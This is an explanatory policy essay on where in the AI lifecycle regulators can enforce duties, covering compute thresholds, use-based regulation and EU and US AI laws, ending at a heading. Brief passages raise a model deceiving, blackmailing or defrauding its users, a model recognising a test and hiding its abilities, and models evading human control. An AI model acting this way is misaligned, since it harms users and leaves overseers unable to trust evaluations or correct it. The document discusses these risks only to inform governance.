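# Where in the AI lifecycle regulators can enforce obligations: deployment, integration, logging, evaluation and human oversight

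## The stages of an AI system's life and what makes a duty enforceable

The life cycle of an AI system consists of collecting data, training a model, testing it, releasing it, building it into a product, using the product, monitoring its performance and eventually withdrawing it. A legislature can attach a duty to any of these stages. Whether a regulator can enforce that duty depends a good deal on the stage, because different organisations act at each one and outsiders can see some stages far better than others.

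Lists of the stages vary. The AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, has seven. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) sets them out, from planning and design to the people the system affects. The chart in Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *How is the AI lifecycle regulated?* (2024) uses only design, development and deployment, and shows general European law alongside AI law at each stage. For instance, copyright and data protection law apply when developers gather data, and product liability law applies once the system is in use. For enforcement, the most important divisions are the points where control passes from one organisation to another, or where something private becomes public.

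Most duties fall on one of three roles. A provider develops an AI model or system and supplies it under its own name. An integrator builds somebody else's model into a product, sometimes modifying the model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. For example, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. A software firm pays for access to the model and uses it to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. An employer buys the tool and interviews the highest-ranked applicants. The laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the integrator and the employer is the deployer.

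A real company can fill several roles at once. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from a legal research institute, gives the example of Google, which rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and runs its own chatbot. The law can also change a company's role. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a firm further down the chain that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. High-risk systems include those for listed sensitive fields such as hiring, so an employer whose own engineers heavily reworked the CV tool could end up with a provider's duties.

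### From data collection to withdrawal

The laboratory collects its data from the web, from licensed sources and from companies that label examples by hand. The software firm may add its own data, such as old CVs and the hiring decisions that followed. This stage also includes implicitly accepting choices that others made earlier about sampling and labelling, according to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). That has already caused trouble in hiring, where Amazon abandoned an experimental algorithm that favoured men. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, trace this bias to historical data in which male applicants heavily outnumbered women.

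Outsiders learn very little about training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 items of information. The developers earned an average of 15% of the points for disclosing properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight earned none. The index measures disclosure, so a regulator with the power to demand documents could see more.

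Training takes place inside the laboratory or on a cloud company's machines, and outsiders can see its scale more easily than its content. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, and LawAI points out that some of these data centres show up in satellite images. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates how much computing power leading developers use for research, training and inference (running a trained model to produce outputs). Satellite images and computing estimates don't show what the engineers rewarded, filtered out or noticed going wrong. Training-compute thresholds, rules that apply once a model's training has used more than a set number of calculations, are attractive partly because scale is easier to see. But companies volunteer little even about scale. Only IBM and Writer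 told Wan and colleagues how much computation their final training run had used.

Evaluation means testing a model or system for its abilities, failures or risks. The laboratory does most of it and sometimes brings in outside testers. Outsiders see the results the laboratory publishes, often without enough detail to repeat the test. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score reflects answers the model had already seen. The software firm also needs its own tests, because a good general score is weak evidence of how well the model ranks nurses or welders.

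Release is the most public stage. The laboratory announces a model, opens access to it or publishes it for download, and sets terms of use. Average disclosure on release practices was 69%, and all thirteen companies published a change log. Many duties under the AI Act are triggered when a model or system is placed on the market, which means first made available in the EU. There is no comparable event when a company uses a model only internally.

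Integration is much harder to follow. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart the links between AI organisations from public sources. Starting with 36 large model providers, they collected over 13,000 documents and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They warn, however, that public documents omit private deals. A rejected applicant or a journalist may have no way to learn which laboratory's model the CV tool uses.

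The firms in the chain can know almost as little. Downstream firms often have limited visibility into upstream processes, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the final user may not know of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier does not know it created the risk, or because the risk arises only when separate components interact. Suppose the laboratory's model writes slightly shorter summaries of CVs with career breaks, and the software firm's scoring formula rewards detail. Each component could pass its own tests, but together they would rank parents who took time off lower on the employer's list.

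Once the employer starts ranking real people, the best evidence of the tool's effects accumulates in the employer's files, which record who applied, how the tool ranked them and who got an interview. A rejected applicant often sees only the rejection. The laboratory may know little more about individual outcomes, and it discloses little of what it does know about usage (average disclosure on usage data was 25%). Use is still a promising stage to examine for a regulator that can obtain the files. LawAI favours this layer because harms there can be observed and measured, and because agencies for employment, medicines and road safety already have powers over it.

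Each of the three organisations can monitor something different. The laboratory can watch traffic to its model if customers reach it through the laboratory's servers, the software firm hears complaints from its customers, and the employer learns how its recruits turned out. The public gets incident reports, and Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 of them in 2025. That count depends on somebody noticing a problem, so it may never include a CV tool that quietly ranks qualified people too low.

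Withdrawal gets less attention, though *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes it among its tests of a country's AI policy. When a laboratory retires a model, the software firm may have to move its tool to a successor that ranks people differently. Outsiders can read the retirement notice but can't easily tell whether old copies are still running, and a laboratory can't recall a model it has published for download. Someone also has to keep the employer's old records readable after the tool is withdrawn.

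### Four conditions for an enforceable duty

A regulator can enforce a duty when there is an identifiable duty-holder it can reach, a trigger it can observe, evidence that someone can check, and an effective sanction. These conditions largely follow LawAI's account of enforcement, but they separate the trigger from the broader question of whether anyone can observe compliance. The separation is useful because a regulator may have full power to inspect and still not know that there is anything to inspect.

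A regulator lacks reach when the person responsible is abroad, anonymous or one of many contributors to a diffuse harm. A duty's trigger is the event that creates it, such as a release or a sale. According to LawAI, evidence of compliance is fairly easy to check for some requirements, such as whether a developer submitted a model for review before release, and harder for others, such as whether a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments. For the harder ones, regulators rely on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and detect fewer violations. Enforcement also requires an agency with legal authority, technical staff and a budget.

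The certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, partly because a likely fine can have a higher expected cost than a larger but unlikely one. A company with a 1% chance of paying a $1 million fine loses $10,000 on average, while one with a 50% chance of paying a $100,000 fine loses $50,000. Regulators can also use sanctions other than fines, as when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to delete entire models after egregious misuse of data, which removes what the breach helped to build.

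For the duty "train the model safely", the duty-holder is easy to name because few laboratories train the largest models, although some of them are in China, beyond the practical reach of a European or American agency. The trigger is weak because training starts without any public event. Even with a compute threshold, the regulator relies on the laboratory or its cloud supplier to report that a run has crossed it.

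This duty is hard to enforce mainly because a breach is hard to prove, and without proof the size of the fine hardly matters. LawAI considers it extremely difficult to define "safe enough", because any set of tests can miss new kinds of failure and developers can tune a model to pass the tests they expect. Harm also depends on the setting, since the same model can help someone write a CV and help an employer reject it. A laboratory accused of unsafe training could nearly always produce some tests that its model passed, and the regulator would have no agreed standard to judge them against.

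A duty to "keep records of each decision for six months" resembles a logging duty in the AI Act. It falls on the employer, which usually has premises, staff and a bank account in the country where it hires. Each ranking triggers the duty. The regulator can't see the rankings from outside, but it can see job advertisements, receive complaints and ask the software firm for a customer list. Checking compliance is easy because an inspector can pick an applicant and a date and ask for the record. A missing record is itself a breach, so nobody has to prove that the ranking was unfair. A modest fine may be enough because an inspection could easily expose a missing record.

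Record-keeping has its own problems. Thousands of employers are harder to supervise than a handful of laboratories, and LawAI argues that a fragmented industry can make direct regulation impractical. The records may be on the software firm's servers. An applicant who complains in the seventh month may find that the records are gone, and an employer can keep complete records of a thoroughly biased tool. Making a duty easier to check often means requiring less of what the law was meant to achieve. A legislature could make the training duty easier to enforce too, by narrowing it to, say, "send the regulator your test results before release", but a laboratory could then comply in full and still release a dangerous model.

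### Rules on planning, technology and results

Regulators of food and chemicals met this trade-off long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's activity they apply to. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to analyse its risks and write procedures for dealing with them. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts and prescribes the equipment or methods it uses. A performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the firm.

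The AI Act contains examples of two of these. Article 9 is a planning rule because it requires a risk-management process throughout a high-risk system's life. Article 10 sets standards for the statistical properties of training data. Coglianese and Crum treat it as prescriptive, so it belongs with the technology rules. LawAI's suggested bias thresholds for hiring would be a rule on results. For example, the CV tool's shortlisting rate for women might have to stay within a set distance of its rate for men.

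Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulating results works best when the government can measure them cheaply, and prescribing technology works best when firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. When neither condition holds, planning rules have the strongest case, because firms know their own risks better than the government does. Their main example is food safety. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which rarely catches microbes. Under the newer system, a plant must identify the hazards at every step, choose the control points where it can reduce them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep extensive records. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

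Coglianese and Crum argue that AI belongs in the same category, since its uses are too varied and change too fast for fixed technical standards or uniform performance tests. That seems right for the laboratory's general-purpose model but less convincing for the CV tool, which does one job with countable results. They accept that performance tests can suit narrow applications such as automated braking. A legislature would still have to choose what to count. LawAI reports that researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with one another.

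A weakness of planning rules is that a firm can write a good plan and ignore it. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to prepare plans for reducing that use and to have a state-authorised planner certify them, but does not require firms to carry the plans out. Even so, Coglianese and Crum cite studies linking planning rules to lower toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. It is uncertain whether these benefits would carry over to AI, because food inspectors can test meat for bacteria, while regulators have no equally settled test for a general-purpose model.

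### What different kinds of evidence can show

An argument can show that a duty will fail if certain assumptions hold, such as that results are too costly to measure, but not how often those assumptions hold. A legal text sets out who owes what to whom, from which date and under what maximum penalty. It doesn't show whether anyone complies, and it may not yet be in force. Colorado, for example, enacted a law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024 and then delayed it until at least June 2026.

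Technical assessments examine whether a log, test or monitoring tool can do what lawmakers assume it can. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) separates controls, such as documentation and assigned responsibilities, from testing. Controls let an inspector trace who did what, and tests provide evidence of how the system behaves. A successful assessment shows that compliance is possible, but it does not show that firms will pay for it.

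Experiments are the best guide to cause and effect. A researcher can give one group of recruiters the tool's ranking, withhold it from another and compare their choices. But participants usually know that nobody's job is at stake, and they may behave differently from a recruiter with 300 applications and a deadline. Field studies look at real firms under a real law, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know, but if an employer has published nothing, researchers may be unable to tell whether it broke the law or never fell under it.

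An enforcement case proves that an agency has, at least once, found a breach and obtained a penalty or settlement. Agencies choose their cases and probably favour the ones they expect to win, so their successes are a poor guide to how many breaches go undetected.

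## Arguments for regulating use rather than training, and the replies

Supporters of use-based regulation want legislatures to leave training largely alone and place duties on the organisations that put AI to work. John deVadoss states the position in the title of an essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. The reasoning usually rests on some mix of these premises:

- Whether a model does harm depends on the setting in which someone uses it.
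- Once a laboratory has released a model, other people can copy it at almost no cost, so rules on the original soon stop mattering.
- The organisations that use AI on other people, such as employers and hospitals, are local and easy to identify.
- Training looks the same whatever the model will later do, so an inspector who watches it learns little.

Most critics accept that use needs rules. They doubt that rules on use are enough.

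### Harm depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the premise about context in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology). Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell an employee that a project is overdue and ask her to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer could stop its model writing phishing emails only by stopping it writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences elsewhere, for example in email scanners.

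*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) applies similar reasoning to a draft of the AI Act that proposed risk-management and accuracy duties for general-purpose models. One language model might search legal documents, write advertisements and grade essays, and good design at the laboratory can't guarantee that it will be fair in each job. An article in Fortune (2026) extends the point to testing before release, which would have to cover every tool a model might later use, including tools not yet invented. The article therefore recommends continuous evaluation in real use.

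This is convincing for the CV tool because most of the evidence about hiring is in the employer's files. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend rules triggered by training, but they also want discrimination in hiring covered by rules on the application as well as the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they acknowledge that it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. It is also limited because some outputs, such as sexual abuse images of children, are harmful whatever anybody does with them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

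A more serious difficulty is that a deployer may be unable to detect or fix a fault in the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives the example of a model that deceives people. The model would have acquired this tendency in training, and users would generally have little ability to detect it. If the model blackmailed or defrauded its own users, it would make little sense to place duties on those users.

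Engler, who wants the law to concentrate on use, concedes much of this. Many customers reach a model only through an API, a connection that lets them send requests without holding the model. They can't examine the model's internals, and because the laboratory charges by the amount of data, extensive routine testing is expensive. Engler would require developers to hand over the model itself, with documentation, whenever they sell it for a high-risk use such as hiring. The downstream firm could then test it freely and take full responsibility. He admits that transferring models this way would probably make malicious use slightly worse.

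Without such a transfer, a duty on the employer to prevent faults in the model meets only some of the conditions for enforcement. The regulator can reach the employer and see that it is hiring. But the laboratory has the evidence of what caused the fault, and a fine can't make the employer repair something it doesn't control. A fine could still lead employers to drop the tool, and losing enough customers might lead the laboratory to fix the model. That route is slow, and it wouldn't help much if competing models had the same fault.

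### Copying and open weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers that a short program combines with the user's input. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) distinguishes releasing a model (giving other people the weights and code) from deploying it (running a system that uses them). Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the training approach behind today's language models, argues that a developer has no technical way to confine released weights to one group of people, or to stop anyone fine-tuning them (training the model a little further to change its behaviour).

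Howard's example is Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answers on Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs followed the Chinese government's line. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version answered quite differently on both topics. California's SB 1047, a bill on large models that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have left the original developer responsible unless the later fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computation. Howard concludes that a developer can't show that a model is safe before release, because someone can always modify it afterwards. He would regulate deployment but not release.

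But if nobody can recall a released model, the last chance to prevent some harms comes before release. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that even a test just before release can come too late, because by then a dangerous model already exists inside the laboratory, where someone could steal it or release it by accident. Meta's LLaMA model got out unintentionally. The article also reports that researchers have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. Under its proposal, governments would decide which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development starts.

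This argument is strongest for severe and irreversible harms, such as help with a biological weapon. It is much weaker for a biased CV ranking, because the software firm can correct the ranking and a court can award compensation. Evidence is also a problem for the argument. The article warns that dangerous abilities may become apparent only in use and that an advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, which makes a guarantee given before development harder to believe. A regulator could easily find the laboratory and fine it for having no guarantee, but would struggle to tell a good guarantee from a bad one.

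Use-based rules are also hard to apply to open-weight models, because there may be no operator to regulate. A fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home has no customer account, and no supplier monitors the traffic. The regulator may not know who used the model, or that anyone did. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggests that this problem will extend to advanced abilities, since open models that run on a personal computer are likely to match any new frontier ability in less than a year.

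Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. That would cover companies that run open models for customers, but not people who run them on their own machines. Howard accepts that a law on deployment can't physically stop people from removing safeguards and can only make some conduct illegal. The same is true of most criminal law, but someone who runs a model at home has little reason to expect to be caught.

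The objection is much weaker when the user is a business. An employer that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers still advertises jobs, rejects applicants and keeps files, so an inspector can treat it like any other employer.

Duties on the model don't solve the fraudster problem either, unless they stop the laboratory from releasing the weights. Engler points out that people can adapt even a well-designed language model to produce abuse. Howard warns that blocking release would concentrate power in large companies, push open development out of California and prevent outsiders from studying the best models. The disagreement is largely about whether the extra danger from releasing a particular model outweighs those losses. The answer may differ between a model that helps with phishing and one that helps with pathogens.

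### Deployers are easy to find

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, by the investment firm a16z, defends existing law. The firm invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in lighter rules on developers. Its piece gives the example of someone who hurts another person with a hammer, where the law punishes the attacker and does not separately regulate hammer-making. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praises the US Federal Trade Commission for banning fake reviews without pursuing the makers of models that can write them. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard proposes focusing regulation on high-risk uses in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

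The premise holds well for ordinary businesses such as employers, hospitals and banks, but not for anonymous criminals. Whether it holds becomes less clear as AI systems act more independently. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht expects some AI agents to serve many users at once or act on vague instructions, which would make it harder to say whose conduct the law should punish.

Use-based laws can also define their scope badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that could materially affect access to jobs, insurance, education and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it covered small steps leading to the final one. An employer who posted a vacancy on social media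 might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the post. Using a language model to draft the job description might also have required one.

A court might have read the bill more narrowly. Still, a regulator can't observe every drafted job description, and millions of harmless uses would generate paperwork that nobody would have time to read. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such duties to discourage firms from adopting AI, or to shift decisions about it to senior management from the staff who might find good uses for it. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee compared regulating a general-purpose model one use at a time to a losing game of "whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks (testimony on openparliament.ca).

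A narrower law, triggered by an event such as the rejection of a job applicant, could avoid much of this. But legislators would have to list in advance the uses they cared about, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can foresee the important ones.

### Training-compute thresholds

An inspector can learn little from a model's training about how people will later use it. As Howard describes training, the weights begin as random numbers, and the program adjusts them slightly, many times over, to bring the model's predictions of the next word in a text closer to the real word. Nothing in this procedure shows whether a future user will teach children or defraud pensioners. Howard therefore objects to SB 1047's requirement that developers, before they begin training a model, have the ability to shut it down. If engineers connect the model to outside systems during training, he counts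 that as deployment and would regulate it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that training may be when a model acquires dangerous tendencies, but they agree that these are hardest to identify during training. A duty triggered by finding them would therefore be unreliable, and it would give laboratories a reason not to look for them.

Legislators have used scale as a substitute by setting thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an NVIDIA A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a run of that size would occupy about 53,000 chips for a week. Under their optimistic assumptions, renting the chips for the final run would cost roughly $7 million. A provider above the threshold must notify the European Commission,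 evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, for reporting to the government. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither threshold accounted for inference.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She found no policy that justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Problems such as toxic text and leaks of memorised data already appear in much smaller models. She also gives examples of small models outperforming large ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters (the numbers a model learns). This comparison is weaker evidence against thresholds than it seems, because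 training compute also depends on the amount of data, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use a lot of compute. She argues more broadly that better data and methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

### How a model below the threshold can match one above it

The clearest recent change is extra computation at inference. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times, before answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the effect, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

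effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and a user then uses 10,000 (10^4) times the normal computation on each answer. By the rule, the model would perform about as well as one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or roughly 6 × 10^26, operations, which is above both the EU and the old US thresholds. Ord rounds this to 10^27. By the same rule, about 27 times the normal inference computation would be enough to match a model at the EU threshold.

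The research Ord cites suggests that the multiplier is between 0.5 and 1, and even at 0.5 the model in the example would match one trained with 10^26 operations. With many techniques, more inference eventually stops helping, though Ord reports that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computation as its small o1-mini model. The gains are largest in mathematics, programming and other work with many steps or checkable answers, and may be much smaller for ranking CVs. The extra computation is expensive, but a criminal may need it for only a few important tasks.

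Agent software also adds ability, by giving a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In Ansari's account, the ability then comes from the software as well as the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. An integrator may build agent software long after the laboratory has finished its tests.

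Developers can compress a model through distillation, training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" so that it keeps much of the teacher's ability. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but was trained below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. The firm adds that such a model may still fall under the EU rules, because the AI Act also lets officials classify models using benchmarks and other technical indicators. These criteria can cover some models that the compute threshold misses, but only if somebody tests them.

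The largest laboratories' own choices have also weakened the link between training compute and capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published while GPT-4 was still a leading model, defended thresholds because the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations had OpenAI continued its earlier pattern. Instead, it used less than GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and expected GPT-6 to use more. The decline may therefore have been temporary, but for at least one generation OpenAI produced a better model with less training compute.

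### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer Hooker by proposing a narrower role for thresholds. They accept that training compute is a very crude measure of risk. It correlates with how accurately a model predicts text, which correlates with what the model can do, which in turn correlates with how dangerous it might be, and none of these correlations is perfect. They would use the threshold only to select models for notification and closer examination. Evaluations would then determine what precautions the developer must take.

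The main argument for thresholds based on training computation is that a company can estimate computation before training begins, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists or count users until it has some. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that mistakes matter less when the duty is light. If a threshold only requires registration, including a harmless model usually just creates some unnecessary paperwork.

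This is a good defence against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. It is a weaker answer to the problem of distilled models and small models with large inference budgets, because models below the threshold are never evaluated. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also treats thresholds as an imprecise way to pre-select models, and Ansari thinks they need further rules for what happens after training.

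One possible way to fix a training-compute threshold is to count inference compute too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, with a weight for each. Ord sees a serious problem with any such change, because whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on how people use it as well as on the model itself. A provider could release a model below the threshold, and a customer's use could then push it over. The threshold would partly become a rule on use, and the regulator would need to know what the customer was doing. Ord also considers a lower threshold for models with post-training that lets them benefit from heavy inference, but thinks it would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

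Even counting training operations is difficult, because it is unclear which ones to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should cover failed runs restarted from an earlier point, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. An introductory note to the AI Act suggests including artificial data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10% to 20% for post-training, so excluding it now leaves out more computation.

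A threshold is easier to enforce than "train the model safely", because an inspector can easily check whether a company sent a notification. But the trigger is still weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, US and UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify the figures that companies report. Heim and Koessler think cloud companies could confirm these figures without seeing the model's design, but a laboratory with its own data centre has no outside cloud company to confirm them.

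A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26, and warns that this could strain regulators. Hooker would adjust the threshold automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance. That would limit regulators' workload, but a company might not know whether it was covered until it saw what its competitors had released.

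### Regulating large developers as organisations

Rules on products and customers can miss what a laboratory does with a model it never sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. Leicht worries that a company could lose control of an internal model, and that competition could push developers to launch unsafe products and accept the penalty. Howard would count internal deployment as use, so a use-based law could cover it in principle. In practice, there is again no public event to alert the regulator, and current law also has gaps in this area.

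Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the organisation itself. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms produce the most advanced systems. The dollar figure is illustrative, and a legislature could use spending on computation instead.

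They compare AI developers with banks. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, so regulators can examine drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer is more like the bank because people keep finding new ways to attack its models, and because a fault in one model can spread if the company uses that model to build or monitor others.

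This would also avoid arguments about when a change to a model makes it a new one. A covered developer might have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on its tests for them. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whether it called them a release, an update or something else. The rules could cover theft of research secrets and sabotage by employees, which no test of a model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from public disclosure to the continuous inspections that nuclear plants undergo, but don't choose a level of strictness.

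The proposal does well on the first two conditions for enforcement because the firms are few and well known, at least within the United States, and annual spending changes more slowly than model design. A company could split its research between subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have methods for treating related companies as one. Spending still needs a definition. A large technology company would have to decide how much of its engineers' time counted as general AI research, and it would have a reason to choose a low figure if it was near the limit.

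An inspector can check that a report arrived, that a risk officer exists and that staff followed a written procedure, but it is much harder to discover that engineers saw a worrying result and left it out of the report. Sanctions would also have to be large, because a company spending $1 billion a year on research could treat a modest fine as a business expense.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most about leaving out smaller firms. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders, a law for the biggest spenders would miss many of those models. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on possession would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they favour heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still think the largest developers would need separate supervision, because new kinds of risk would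 probably appear at those firms first.

### Duties at every stage

AI Now Institute's *Regulate AI Throughout the Entire Life Cycle of Development* asks US states to regulate everything from data collection to deployment, with independent testing throughout and enough specialist staff to enforce the rules. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe two traditions that such a law would have to combine. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people use it, for example by testing a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers on advanced models usually look for dangers that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

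A sensible version would give each duty to the organisation that holds the evidence. For the CV tool, the laboratory would disclose its tests and known weaknesses, the software firm would test the rankings, and the employer would keep records of real decisions. If the employer's records showed that applicants with career breaks did badly, a regulator could check whether the software firm had tested for this, and the laboratory's documents might help explain the cause.

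Imposing duties at every stage creates duplication. Leicht complains that the EU AI Act already subjects some systems to general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once. Someone must also check compliance with each extra duty, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators' time and technical skill to be scarce for years. A legislature that imposed all these duties without funding inspectors might get less enforcement than one that imposed a few and had them checked properly.

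Several duties can also leave nobody responsible for the combined result, as in the career-break example, where each component could pass its own tests. A law would need to assign that responsibility. The software firm seems the best candidate, since it chose the model and the scoring formula and can test them together before an employer uses the tool.

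## What current laws require at release, integration and use

The EU AI Act imposes duties across the whole supply chain, from the laboratory that trains a model to the employer that uses it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers of the largest models, and they address catastrophes rather than decisions about individual people. As of December 2026, the AI Act is partly in force, SB 53 has applied since January, and RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027.

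The table lists the main duties. The maximum EU fine is the higher of the two figures, with lower caps for smaller firms. Turnover means worldwide annual turnover. Both state laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Stage | Duty | Who owes it | Evidence it produces | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
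|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a general-purpose model | AI Act, Article 53: document the model, inform integrators, summarise training data | Provider of the model | Technical file, public summary | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
| Evaluation of the largest models | AI Act, Article 55: test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Provider of the model | Test results, incident reports | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
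| Release of a high-risk system | AI Act, Articles 9, 11 and 43: manage risks, write documentation, assess conformity | Provider of the system, often the integrator | Risk file, technical documentation, signed declaration | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Integration | AI Act, Article 25: take on the provider's duties after certain changes | Integrator or deployer that makes the change | The provider's documents, for the changed system | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
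| Use of a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 26: follow instructions, assign human oversight, keep logs | Deployer | Logs, notices to the people affected | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| After release of a high-risk system | AI Act, Articles 72 and 73: monitor performance, report serious incidents | Provider of the system | Monitoring plan, incident reports | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
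| Release and use | AI Act, Article 50: disclose chatbots, mark artificial content | Provider or deployer | Notices, marks in the content | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2026 |
| Release and use | AI Act, Article 5: avoid banned practices | Provider and deployer | Outputs and safeguards | €35 million or 7% of turnover | February 2025 (two new bans from December 2026) |
| Release | SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model | Large frontier developer | Published documents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
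| Internal use and incidents | SB 53: send risk summaries every three months, report incidents within 15 days | Large frontier developer | Confidential summaries and reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| Release, internal use and incidents | RAISE: much the same duties, but report incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developer | Published documents, confidential summaries and reports | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2027 |
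| Development or operation in New York | RAISE: register with the state | Large frontier developer | Disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | January 2027 |

### The AI Act's timetable after the 2026 amendment

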